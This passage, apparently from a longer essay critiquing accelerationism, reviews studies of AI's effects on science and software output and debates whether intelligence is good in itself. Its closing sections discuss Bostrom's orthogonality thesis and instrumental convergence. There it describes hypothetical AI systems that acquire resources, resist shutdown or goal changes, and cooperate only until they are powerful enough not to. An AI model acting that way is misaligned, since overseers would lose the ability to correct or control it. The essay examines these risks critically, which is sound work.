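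Some of this is a benefit, because a biologist who spends less time struggling with English has more time for biology. The evidence on quality is less encouraging. More complex prose made a paper more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if it was written without AI, but less likely if it was written with AI. Kusumegi and his co-authors found the same reversal in 28,000 referee reports from a machine-learning conference. Editors therefore have more papers to judge and can no longer treat polished writing as a sign of careful work, the kind of strain on attention that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

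However, authors who adopted AI cited more books, and the papers they cited were slightly newer and less famous. This counts against the fear that AI will lead everyone to cite the same few famous papers. It is compatible with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, because scientists can read more widely and still choose to work where data are plentiful.

### Software as a test case

Software is a useful comparison because researchers can follow it from the first line of code to the user. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review and the company accepts. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests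 from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and his co-authors attribute about a 1.46-fold increase to AI, after allowing for changes that affected the whole company. That estimate is uncertain. Two other methods, which compare each AI user only with colleagues who had not yet started using it, gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

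The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than the total, so developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review filled much of the gap. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes, so quality did not suddenly collapse. He and his colleagues say their checks do not show how much the extra code was worth.

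Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of AI tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI |
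|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Counting lines of code overstates the gain, because AI often writes longer code than necessary. But the effect also shrinks at later stages, from 2.8 times as many commits to 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer and his colleagues think human work at each later stage limits how much gets through. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code arriving at a stage and the human effort there, so one is a poor substitute for the other. With the values that best fit the oldest tools, even unlimited output from one stage would raise the output of the next by at most about 59 per cent.

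More software releases have not brought more use either. Developers released about 100,000 new iPhone apps in April 2026, compared with 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome browser extensions also did not increase.

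Demirer and his co-authors cannot tell whether many of the new apps are poor or users have not had time to find the good ones. A few excellent apps could also have replaced worse ones without raising total use, since people have only so much time to spend on their phones. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may include some of the most valuable work. The study is strong evidence that lines of code are a poor measure of useful software, but weaker evidence that users have gained nothing.

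### Tools for researchers, or researchers?

An accelerationist can reply that all these studies concern people who use AI inside institutions designed for human work. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly objected that it describes AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the leaders of AI companies are talking about very different future systems. An AI system that did all the research itself would not need a university job, so it would have no reason of its own to publish weak papers. It could also test its code more thoroughly than most scientists do. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer himself partly blames the gap on workflows from before AI.

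This is a good reply to the points about careless users and careers, but not to the point about data, because a system that does all the research still has to get measurements. Such a system also wouldn't give doctors or customers more time to consider new products. AI companies have incentives of their own, and Narayanan and Kapoor accuse them of wanting impressive headlines. Even when an OpenAI model did most of the work on hundreds of mathematical results, people still had to check many of them.

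Software may provide an early answer. If human work at the later stages causes the gap, the gap should shrink as AI takes over those stages. Agents that work alone already show some sign of this. They raised pull requests by 72 per cent but commits by only 34 per cent, apparently because they can prepare a whole pull request themselves. If releases start to catch up with code, and use then catches up with releases, today's figures will have been a poor guide to full automation. If releases multiply but use stays flat, the problem is the products or the users' attention, and automating more of the production will not fix it.

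Science would need a more deliberate test. A funder could randomly assign research areas, with equal budgets, either to scientists with AI tools or to an AI system that picks its own questions. Independent laboratories would repeat a random sample of the results. Some years later, reviewers who did not know where each result came from would judge whether anyone had used it. The funder would count failed projects too and ignore the number of papers. If the AI systems produced many more results that held up and proved useful, the evidence from today's tools would no longer matter much. If they produced only more papers, Narayanan and Kapoor's paradox would apply to them as well.

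### Who gains from an invention

The estimate Andreessen cites, that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value they create, comes from a 2004 paper by William Nordhaus. He compared productivity growth with profits in American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. When an innovation makes something cheaper to produce, a firm can either cut its price, which benefits customers, or keep the price and take the saving as profit.

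He estimated that innovators at first kept about 7 per cent of an innovation's value, and that this share shrank by about a fifth each year as competitors caught up. Their share averages 2.2 per cent over the innovation's whole life. This gives Andreessen a good argument for more research, because firms that keep so little of the value may invest too little in creating it.

The estimate leaves out harm because Nordhaus measures the benefit by productivity growth, meaning more output from the same labour and equipment. The usual statistics do not subtract the damage that products do to other people. From the 1920s, for example, oil companies added lead to petrol to make engines run better, and the lead in exhaust fumes harmed children's brains for decades. Productivity figures include the improvement in engines but mostly omit the harm to children.

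Suppose an innovation is worth $100 million to its makers and customers, and the makers keep $2 million. If it also does $150 million of damage to other people, society is $50 million worse off, but the innovator's share is still 2 per cent. Productivity statistics also miss some benefits, such as free software and longer lives, so leaving out such damage doesn't prove that technology does less good than Andreessen thinks.

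Nordhaus's estimate also describes an economy in which competitors could usually copy a good idea. If a few companies controlled the best AI systems and nobody else could match them, their share of the gains might be much larger and last much longer. The estimate is also an average over half a century of very different inventions, so it is a weak basis for predicting who will gain from a single new technology.

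### Adoption and access

Benefits can take a very long time to arrive. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the last natural case was in 1977. Computers spread more quickly, yet in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He and colleagues cite research showing that companies gained from computers only when they also reorganised their work and trained their staff. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman sees the same paradox returning with AI in science.

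AI coding tools have spread much faster than computers did, but their effect on total output is still smaller than the results for individual users might suggest. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions (small units of code) in the United States, a shrinking lead over other countries, and that this has raised programmers' output by 3.6 per cent. Old systems also slow adoption. At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI raised output by about 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022, but by only about 12 per cent in older ones, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

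A delay alone does not reduce the eventual gain. Suppose hospitals take 15 years to adopt a new treatment, and AI raises the number of new treatments from 10 a year to 100. Patients notice no difference for 15 years and then receive 100 new treatments a year. The result is worse if hospitals can introduce only 20 a year, because the backlog grows by 80 every year. Patients would still benefit if hospitals chose the best 20, but their gain would be much smaller than the tenfold increase in discovery.

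A medical advance can reach some people years before others. Doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with effective combinations of drugs in 1996, for more than $10,000 a year per patient. Most people with HIV lived in Africa and could not pay, and millions died over the following years. In 2001 Cipla, an Indian manufacturer, offered a combination for about $350 a year. The lower price did not require a new medical discovery. AI might help by finding cheaper ways to make existing drugs, but patents, competition and money from donors also determined who received HIV treatment.

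## Why some accelerationists hold that intelligence is good in itself

More discoveries may do little for people if hospitals cannot adopt the new treatments or nobody wants the new software. Premise 5, that intelligence is good in itself, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on benefits to people.

Two separate arguments lead to the view that intelligence is good in itself, or to something close to it. Verdon and Bayeslord base one on physics. Supporters of the other, an ethical argument, hold that minds matter whatever they are made of, so AI systems could carry on what is valuable about humanity.

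### The argument from physics

Verdon and Bayeslord scatter the argument through *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. In order, its steps are:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it absorbs more of that energy and releases more of it as heat.
2. Life, intelligence and markets are products of this tendency.
3. Larger and smarter civilisations are therefore more likely than smaller and simpler ones.
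4. People should follow this tendency, which Verdon and Bayeslord call the "will of the universe".

The argument uses two terms from physics. Free energy is energy that can do work, such as the energy in sunlight or petrol. Entropy roughly measures how far energy has spread into a form that can no longer do work. Living things take in free energy and turn it into heat, which raises the entropy of their surroundings. A living thing that copies itself does this faster, so Verdon and Bayeslord treat evolution as an example of the first step.

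Some accelerationists describe intelligence as the same process as evolution, on a shorter timescale. Evolution may need thousands of generations to fit an animal to a new source of food, while an intelligent animal can work out how to get the food in an afternoon. These accelerationists think a market does something similar for a civilisation, because it moves money towards the companies and governments that the civilisation finds useful.

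On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon compares life to a fire that seeks out free energy and grows. He measures a civilisation's growth on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use. A Type I civilisation uses as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, which is nearly 10,000 times what people use now. A Type II civilisation uses the Sun's whole output, about two billion times as much as Type I. A Type III civilisation uses the output of a galaxy.

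### What England's theory establishes

The physicist Jeremy England developed the theory behind the first step and named the tendency dissipative adaptation. If someone shakes a tray of small magnetic parts at a steady rhythm, some arrangements of the parts barely respond, while others absorb a lot of energy, as a child's swing does when pushed at the right moments. The energy may carry the parts into a new arrangement, and if they then release it as heat, they no longer have enough to go back. After many such changes, the parts may end up in an arrangement that looks well suited to the rhythm, even though nobody designed it and the parts did not reproduce.

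England built on a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It compares the chance that a system follows a particular path with the chance that it later runs through the same path backwards:

chance of the reverse path ÷ chance of the forward path = e^(−Q/T)

Q is the heat the system releases on the forward path, and T is the temperature of the surroundings, in units of energy. If a few molecules release heat equal to 10T, the reverse path is about 22,000 times less likely than the forward one. When a billiard ball rolls to a stop, Q/T is about 20 billion billion, so nobody will ever see the heat set the ball rolling again.

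The Crooks relation is exact, but it compares a path only with its own reversal. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out that a path on which a system absorbs energy need not be more likely than a completely different path from the same starting point. The paper describes dissipative adaptation as still "somewhat controversial".

To compare different outcomes, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, derived a longer formula. If a system could end up in state B or state C, then:

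ln(chance of B ÷ chance of C) = Δln Ω + Δln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for B minus the value for C. Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the state, and R is the chance that the system runs back along the paths that usually lead there. Ψ is the average heat released on the way, divided by the temperature, and Φ accounts for variation in that heat. Other things being equal, the system is more likely to reach the state whose formation releases more heat and does so more reliably.

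Other things are seldom equal. If B releases enough extra heat to add 5 to the right-hand side, but high energy barriers on the way to B make the R term −8, the total is −3 and B is about 20 times less likely than C. Extra heat may also make a state harder to leave but no easier to reach. Ψ then rises, R falls by a matching amount, and the chance of reaching the state stays the same.

Perunov and colleagues admit there are good reasons to doubt that such a formula is useful. Finding the chances of reversal can require so much knowledge of the system that a physicist might as well simulate all of it. An exact calculation also depends on events too rare to measure, so they consider only likely paths. Their theory makes it plausible that shaken or heated matter sometimes organises itself in a lifelike way, but it doesn't show that life must appear, and the formula doesn't include intelligence.

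### From heat to intelligence

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, accepts England's derivation but rejects how Verdon and Bayeslord use it. The theory applies to systems that receive energy from an outside source and give off heat to their surroundings. The Earth is such a system because it receives sunlight and radiates heat into space, but as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe supplies it with energy. England's theory therefore can't reveal a "will of the universe", even as a figure of speech.

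The critic also doubts that life makes much difference to how much energy a planet dissipates. A tree turns sunlight into heat, but bare soil would do the same in its place. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives roughly the same total sunlight and turns it into heat without any life. The critic slightly overstates the point, because a dark forest absorbs more light than pale sand. But dark soil can absorb more than the forest, so the amount absorbed depends on colour rather than life, let alone intelligence.

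Dissipating energy and being intelligent are different things. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while an electric kettle uses 2,000 or more and has no intelligence. A forest fire can release in a day the energy that trees took decades to store, and leave far fewer living things in the forest. A computer redesigned to do the same work with half the electricity gives off less heat but is just as capable.

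An accelerationist can reply that efficient machines are cheaper to run, so people run more of them and total energy use rises. This often happens. But the rise is then a side effect of intelligence, and many other things also raise energy use.

Black holes are the most extreme example. Those at the centres of galaxies have more than 100 billion billion times as much entropy as all the stars in the observable universe. The LessWrong critic calculates that dropping nutrients into a black hole would create more entropy than feeding them to bacteria, however long the bacteria went on reproducing. This implies that a civilisation whose goal was to produce entropy should throw itself into a black hole.

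Verdon and Bayeslord plainly don't want that. When they describe the physics, they say that matter converts free energy into entropy, but they say the civilisation they hope for converts it into "utility". Although the black hole is no objection to a goal of more utility, England's theory has no term for utility.

The theory also gives no reason to think that smarter systems always win. Bacteria have flourished for more than three billion years without brains. A person's brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so a brain helps an animal survive only if its benefits outweigh the energy it uses. Intelligence has helped humans enormously, but one success doesn't establish a law. In the interview, Verdon accepts that his claim is statistical and that civilisation's course is not predetermined.

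### From "is" to "ought"

Even if physics did favour larger and smarter civilisations, whether people should want them would still be an open question. The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. Verdon makes this move when he says on the podcast that the laws of physics make the future "better and grander statistically". Physics might show that the future will be grander, if that means using more energy, but showing that it will be better also requires some standard of what is good.

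People are right to resist many of nature's tendencies. For most of history, about half of all children died before adulthood, until doctors and engineers changed that. A commenter on the e/acc notes imagined a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is to return her nutrients to the soil. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, a leading defender of Darwin, argued in 1893 that moral progress depends on fighting the process that drives evolution rather than imitating it.

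Verdon compares thermodynamics to gravity, which people have to obey whether they believe in it or not. The LessWrong critic replies that someone who falls out of a plane doesn't get to choose whether to obey gravity. If people can choose between faster and slower growth, the tendency towards growth is not that kind of law. Even a law that nobody can break doesn't determine what people should aim for. Engineers have to account for gravity when they design a bridge, but their aim is to keep the bridge standing.

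One of Verdon's other reasons for wanting growth is that civilisation must "grow or die". If he is right, people have a good reason to support growth, but only as a means of survival. That reason also depends on the kind of growth, since a civilisation can grow in ways that endanger it.

Verdon also argues that energy use is an objective measure of progress. He objects to measuring progress by how good people feel, because people could score highly by stimulating their brains or scrolling through TikTok forever. He thinks energy use is harder to fake. His objection is a fair criticism of some theories of happiness, but energy use is easy to inflate. A government could double it by heating empty buildings. One commenter on the LessWrong post compares measuring progress by energy use to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write.

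A defender can repair the argument by no longer deriving what is good from physics. On this version, intelligence is valuable for independent reasons, and physics explains only how it spreads. This avoids Hume's objection but gives physics a much smaller role. Physics might show that intelligence is easy to spread, which would be a reason to try, or that it will spread anyway, which would make trying less important.

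Some supporters value intelligence for its own sake without relying on England's theory. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), a sympathetic newsletter, says that people should follow the will of the universe, but predicts that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's. Its support for spreading into space would survive even if England's theory were wrong.

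### Why intelligence might have value of its own

The repaired argument still needs an independent reason to value intelligence. The best one comes from how people think about their own minds. Most people would refuse a pill that made them permanently cheerful but left them with the understanding of a small child, even if they knew someone would look after them. Aristotle thought that a good human life consists largely in using reason well, and John Stuart Mill wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied.

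These examples show that people value more than feeling cheerful, but they don't single out intelligence. Someone who takes the pill also loses friendships, plans, independence and the experience of understanding things. Mill explained his preference by the higher quality of the pleasures an intelligent person can enjoy. All these explanations assume a person who is conscious and has a life to lead.

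The German philosopher Immanuel Kant gave a reason to doubt that intelligence is good in itself. In 1785 he wrote that intelligence, wit and judgement can become extremely bad when the person who has them has a bad will. A clever swindler does more harm than a stupid one, and few people would say his cleverness partly makes up for it. Someone who thinks intelligence is good in itself could consistently reply that the harm outweighs the good of the swindler's cleverness, but intelligence would then be one good among many, and perhaps a minor one.

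### The argument from impartial ethics

The second argument doesn't depend on physics. Its premises are:

1. What matters in the end is minds, meaning their experiences, their achievements or the satisfaction of their preferences.
2. It makes no moral difference what a mind is made of or which species it belongs to.
3. AI systems could have minds that matter in this way.
4. If they did, they could carry on what is valuable even if they replaced humanity.

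Few people would reject the second premise in every case. If aliens could love, grieve and write music, the different chemicals in their cells would not justify torturing them. Many people already accept that the pain of non-human animals matters.

The third premise is harder to establish. Its supporters often use a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's brain cells, one at a time, with electronic parts that do exactly the same job. The person behaves normally throughout and reports no change. If she is conscious at the beginning, it seems strange that her experience would vanish at some point without her noticing. The philosopher John Searle, who doubted such arguments, pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, so a simulation of a brain may not produce experience. Nobody has a test that settles the question, and today's language models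 work much less like a brain than the electronic parts do.

Verdon accepts all these premises. He calls himself a post-humanist, someone who expects and welcomes forms of intelligence that are no longer human. He and Bayeslord argue that consciousness will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. They compare seeing humans as the only model for intelligence to believing that the Sun goes round the Earth, and add that humans would not exist if earlier species had been able to stop new ones from branching off.

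Humans are glad that earlier apes gave way to them, but this does not show that every new kind of mind is an improvement, because any successor, even a cruel one, could be glad to have replaced its predecessors. It shows only that some replacements have turned out well from the survivors' point of view.

Verdon doesn't expect AI to wipe people out. In the podcast he says that people will most likely combine with AI, and that non-biological AI will exist alongside them. He thinks the market will keep AI friendly, because people pay to run the systems that are useful to them. He compares this to how people turned wolves into dogs.

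### Land on intelligence that seeks its own growth

Nick Land goes further than Verdon. In blog posts from the 2010s, he attacked the idea that intelligence is a tool for goals that come from somewhere else. More intelligence usually helps a system achieve its goals, whatever they are. Land concluded that a system devoted to improving its own intelligence will outcompete one devoted to anything else, including serving humanity, and that in the long run the goal of intelligence is therefore its own growth.

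However, a system with a different goal can adopt the same strategy. One whose goal is to make paperclips could spend its first thousand years becoming more intelligent, defeat its rivals and then start making paperclips. Competition would favour systems that pursue growth for the time being, whatever their final goals. Even if Land is right about which systems win, winning doesn't make them good, so the argument from "is" to "ought" fails here as it did before.

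Land also argued that creating a superior mind should come first because it would answer any question better than people can, including the question of what is worth wanting. This is a reason to value intelligence as a source of answers rather than as good in itself. It also assumes that the mind would try to answer the question people asked and would tell them the truth, since a more capable adviser doesn't give better advice if it is secretly working against them.

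### Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta, makes the best-known recent case for welcoming AI successors. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that AI, or humans enhanced with AI, will inevitably take over from people as they are now. His argument has four steps: no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity; researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

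The first and last steps of Sutton's argument are the most doubtful. Countries without a common government have sometimes restricted a technology, as when they phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Power among humans also depends on wealth, allies and weapons, and the most intelligent person in a country seldom runs it. Sutton could reply that differences in intelligence between people are tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence. That makes his last step more plausible for very capable systems, but not certain.

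Sutton accepts that an inevitable succession could still turn out well or badly, and gives separate reasons to think positively about it. One is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building one would be a triumph of that effort. He also asks his audience to take the point of view of the universe, whose history he divides into four stages, which brought stars, planets, life and now designed beings. Living things can copy themselves without knowing how they work, while designed beings could understand and change themselves. In *The future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, Sutton says people should embrace this step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

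As far as anyone knows, the universe has no point of view, so appealing to one amounts to asking people to set aside human interests. A change can look important in a very long history without being good, since an asteroid that sterilised the Earth would also begin a new stage.

Sutton's comparison with children is more persuasive. He says people can choose to regard AI systems as their offspring and take pride in the systems' achievements. Parents hope their children will outlive them, and accept that their children will have different values. Patel agrees that succession is likely, but replies that being human doesn't guarantee being good. The Nazis were human, and people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He adds that parents try to teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm, even though they can't plan their children's lives.

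In response, Sutton asks whether there are any universal values to teach. He thinks humanity's record is poor, so he is open to change, and he finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go the way one wants. But he agrees that teaching general principles makes sense and says that change should be voluntary. The last point is an important concession, because anyone who opposes forced change has a reason to object if AI takes over without people's consent.

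Sutton also favours cooperation among many independent people and AI systems over central control. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he and the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas agreed in a discussion that the aim should be to avoid dominance. Agüera y Arcas also claimed that smarter beings have almost never exterminated less smart ones. But European hunters seeking meat unintentionally exterminated Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, within about 30 years of discovering it.

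### Barnett on replacement

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, makes the argument more precise. He responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2003 that preventing human extinction matters far more than speeding up technology. Bostrom estimated that a civilisation spread across many galaxies could support at least 10^23 human lives. If so, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save 100 billion lives on average, more than 12 times the number of people alive today.

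Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid that kills everybody and leaves no intelligent life behind. He thinks AI is different because AI systems that killed humanity would presumably survive, build a civilisation and perhaps spread across the galaxy. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement, which would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive but would not remove intelligent life from the future.

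He doubts that human values are much better than an AI system's would be. Factory farming shows how badly humans can treat other feeling beings, so AI successors could do as well without being exceptionally moral. He also points out that total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare, usually favours larger populations. He says that because human population growth is slowing, a utilitarian could see faster AI development as a way to increase the number of minds.

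Barnett identifies an important gap in the usual argument, because the death of humanity would not necessarily be the end of everything valuable. But his conclusion depends on how good the AI civilisation would be. If it were worth even 1 per cent less than a human one with 10^23 lives, the loss would equal 10^21 lives, which is far more than eight billion. He can leave these enormous numbers out of the calculation only if the two civilisations would be almost equally good on average, or if the difference is impossible to predict.

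Barnett's main argument is that nobody can foresee how today's choices will affect the world in billions of years, and he bases his case for speed on benefits to people alive now. Critics answer that whoever builds the first very capable AI may have an unusually lasting influence on which values survive. This claim is one of the main points in dispute.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between two properties an AI system might have. It might be able to suffer, which would give people a reason to treat it well, and it might want things that are worth wanting, which would give them a reason to let it shape the future. A system could have either property without the other. For example, one that suffers when it can't make paperclips deserves some sympathy, but its suffering isn't a reason to let it shape the future.

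### Three hard cases

The English philosopher G. E. Moore suggested testing whether something is good in itself by imagining a world that contains nothing else and asking whether it would be good for that world to exist. The table applies a version of this test to three imaginary worlds. Each row shows the answers of someone who thinks that only the thing in the first column is good in itself.

| What is good in itself | Brilliant machines that feel nothing | Brilliant machines with a worthless aim | Many clever but miserable minds |
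|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Good | Good | Good |
| Consciousness | No value | Good if they are conscious | Good |
| Knowledge | Good, if knowledge doesn't require consciousness | Good if they learn anything worth knowing | Good if they learn anything worth knowing |
| Welfare | No value, if welfare requires feeling | Depends on how they feel | Bad |
| Complexity | Good | Good | Good |

Suppose machines fill the galaxy with telescopes and laboratories and prove every theorem anyone could want, but none of them has ever experienced anything. People who value intelligence alone should think this a wonderful outcome. To most others, it would seem pointless, because no one is there to appreciate the knowledge.

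Verdon and Bayeslord answer that such "zombie" minds are no cause for worry, because conscious minds will have an evolutionary advantage. They suppose that an intelligence becomes conscious once it is large and complex enough. If they are right, the first world in the table will never exist. But selection acts only on what a system does, so a zombie that did everything a conscious mind could do would be at no disadvantage. Conscious minds would have an advantage only if some useful ability requires consciousness.

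Humans are some evidence that intelligence brings consciousness, since evolution gave us both. But consciousness may be a by-product, or it may have been the easiest route to intelligence for a brain but not for a computer, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the brain's visual area, can often point to objects they say they can't see. Chess programs beat every human player, and few people think the programs are conscious. The advantage Verdon and Bayeslord expect is possible, but they give no evidence for it.

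Their answer also suggests that they value more than intelligence, since a galaxy of intelligent beings without consciousness would otherwise not be a concern. Verdon talks about the "preciousness of consciousness" and a responsibility to spread it, so his view seems closer to valuing conscious intelligence.

Some utilitarians instead think that what matters is whether beings get what they want, and a system might have wants without feeling anything. But it is hard to say which wants count, since a thermostat works to keep a room at 20 degrees and nobody thinks that opening a window wrongs it.

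According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. An extraordinarily ingenious system could therefore pursue a worthless goal, such as turning planets into paperclips. The LessWrong critic uses a similar example against e/acc, arguing that the best self-copying system in the universe might be a mindless maker of paperclips.

A defender might say that the paperclip maker would discover much physics and that its methods would be beautiful. But then the knowledge or the beauty would be valuable, rather than the intelligence that produced it. If the same system made its paperclips just as cleverly with methods it already had, and learned nothing new, it is hard to say what the world would gain.

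Land's version of the future, in which intelligence seeks only to increase itself, is not obviously better. Intelligence in that future is like a knife that a cook spends his whole life sharpening and never uses. The future would be much more attractive if the growing intelligence also explored, created and enjoyed things, but the appeal would then come from those activities.

**Many clever but miserable minds.** In the last world, a trillion conscious AI systems do excellent research and suffer every moment of their lives. This world has plenty of intelligence, consciousness and knowledge, but still seems worse than an empty one. Someone who thinks intelligence is good in itself can agree if they also think suffering is bad and matters more, but then intelligence alone doesn't determine whether the world is worth creating.

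This case also limits the utilitarian argument for larger populations. Suppose ten billion people have an average welfare of 100 units each, for a total of one trillion. Two trillion AI minds with an average of 1 unit would have a total of two trillion, so their population would be better according to total utilitarianism. If their average were −1, the total would be minus two trillion. Creating more AI minds therefore adds to total welfare only if their average welfare is positive, and nobody yet knows whether an AI system would have a good life, a bad one or no welfare at all.

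Competition gives little assurance that AI systems would be happy. Verdon expects the market to favour systems that are useful to people, as breeders once favoured friendly wolves. But breeding animals to suit buyers has also made them suffer. Pugs' flat faces make it hard for them to breathe, and many chickens raised for meat grow so fast that they have trouble walking.

These cases show that intelligence is at most a small part of what makes a future good, and that most people who praise it also have something else in mind. Intelligence may still have some value of its own.

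### The claims of people who already exist

The impartial argument compares whole futures, which makes it easy to overlook the people in them. A surgeon who lets a patient die can't excuse the death by pointing out that two healthier babies were born that day. The patient had a claim on the surgeon that those births don't cancel. In the same way, creating a trillion happy AI minds would not compensate the eight billion people who died to make room for them.

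Some philosophers go further and say that there is no moral reason to create a happy being, because a being that never exists isn't deprived of anything. Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On this view, the extra minds add nothing to the case for speed, although people would have duties to any minds they did create.

Defenders of the impartial view point out that nearly everyone agrees it would be wrong to create a child whose life would contain nothing but pain. They argue that if the pain in a possible life is a reason not to create it, the happiness in a possible life should be a reason to create it. Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to justify treating the two differently.

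Even if this reply succeeds, a reason to create new minds doesn't justify killing existing ones to replace them, just as the value of having children doesn't allow parents to take another family's house. AI minds wouldn't need the Earth either. It receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so a civilisation of machines could leave the whole planet to humans, use almost all the remaining energy, and still support nearly as many AI minds.

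Sutton and Verdon can say that they never proposed killing anyone. People might gradually merge with machines, or choose to have fewer children while AI systems became more numerous. If everyone who took part did so freely, the objection would be much weaker. But people can agree to this only for themselves. Someone who wants her grandchildren to grow up in a human society could still lose that chance because of other people's choices, and she would have good reason to want a say in how fast society changed.

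## Why greater capability may not bring progress

Premise 4 is that the gains from building AI quickly outweigh the harms. Critics can accept that AI will make many discoveries and still reject it. They argue that very capable AI may have goals nobody wants, that its discoveries will help attackers as well as defenders, and that dangerous inventions may arrive before protections against them.

### Intelligence and goals

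Andreessen bases his claim that intelligence makes everything better on what intelligent people have done. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) doubts that machines will follow the same pattern. He imagines a space of all possible minds, where humans occupy only a small corner. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have little in common, but their brains are almost identical compared with other possible minds. People usually want food, company and a good reputation because they share an evolutionary history, but a machine need not want any of these.

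Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis treats an agent's intelligence as independent of its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end, which can serve any end. If a programmer reverses the scoring in a chess program, the program will search for the worst moves as thoroughly as it searched for the best.

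He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system has too little memory to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent system may not act morally, despite the common objection that it would work out what is right and then do it. David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, so knowing what is right may not be enough. Even if Hume was wrong, the system might have a stronger desire for something else, or lack whatever ability moral understanding requires. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but he could still plan his week with great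 skill.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. Neither he nor Bostrom needs to show that anyone will build one. The thesis implies that nobody can infer from a system's intelligence that it will be kind, but it doesn't imply that AI will be hostile or that companies will give it goals at random. Accelerationists who expect AI to be good therefore need another reason, such as confidence in how companies train it.

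Bostrom guessed that it would be easier to build a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one with human-like values. This now looks doubtful, because language models learn from human writing. Amodei says that they pick up a vast range of human-like motives from it, and that later training selects among them. But human motives include cruelty and the love of power, so a human-like AI would not necessarily be safe.

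### How a harmless goal could become dangerous

A goal as harmless-sounding as calculating pi gives a machine reasons to acquire resources, protect itself and keep that goal. It could calculate more digits with more chips, and none if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. Even a machine with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources afterwards to keep checking that it had made the right number.

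This is a problem for Verdon's view that the market will keep AI friendly. The machine would cooperate with its customers as long as that was the best way to get more digits. If it became powerful enough to get them without customers, it would have no reason to keep cooperating. Its good behaviour as a product would be weak evidence of how it would behave after that. Verdon's comparison with dogs doesn't support his view much, because dogs never became more capable than their breeders.

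Amodei accepts only part of this reasoning. He thinks people who say that AI will inevitably seek power mistake an argument about incentives for a proof, and wrongly assume that an AI system must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He worries instead that training is unpredictable, and that some of the odd behaviour it produces will be persistent and destructive.

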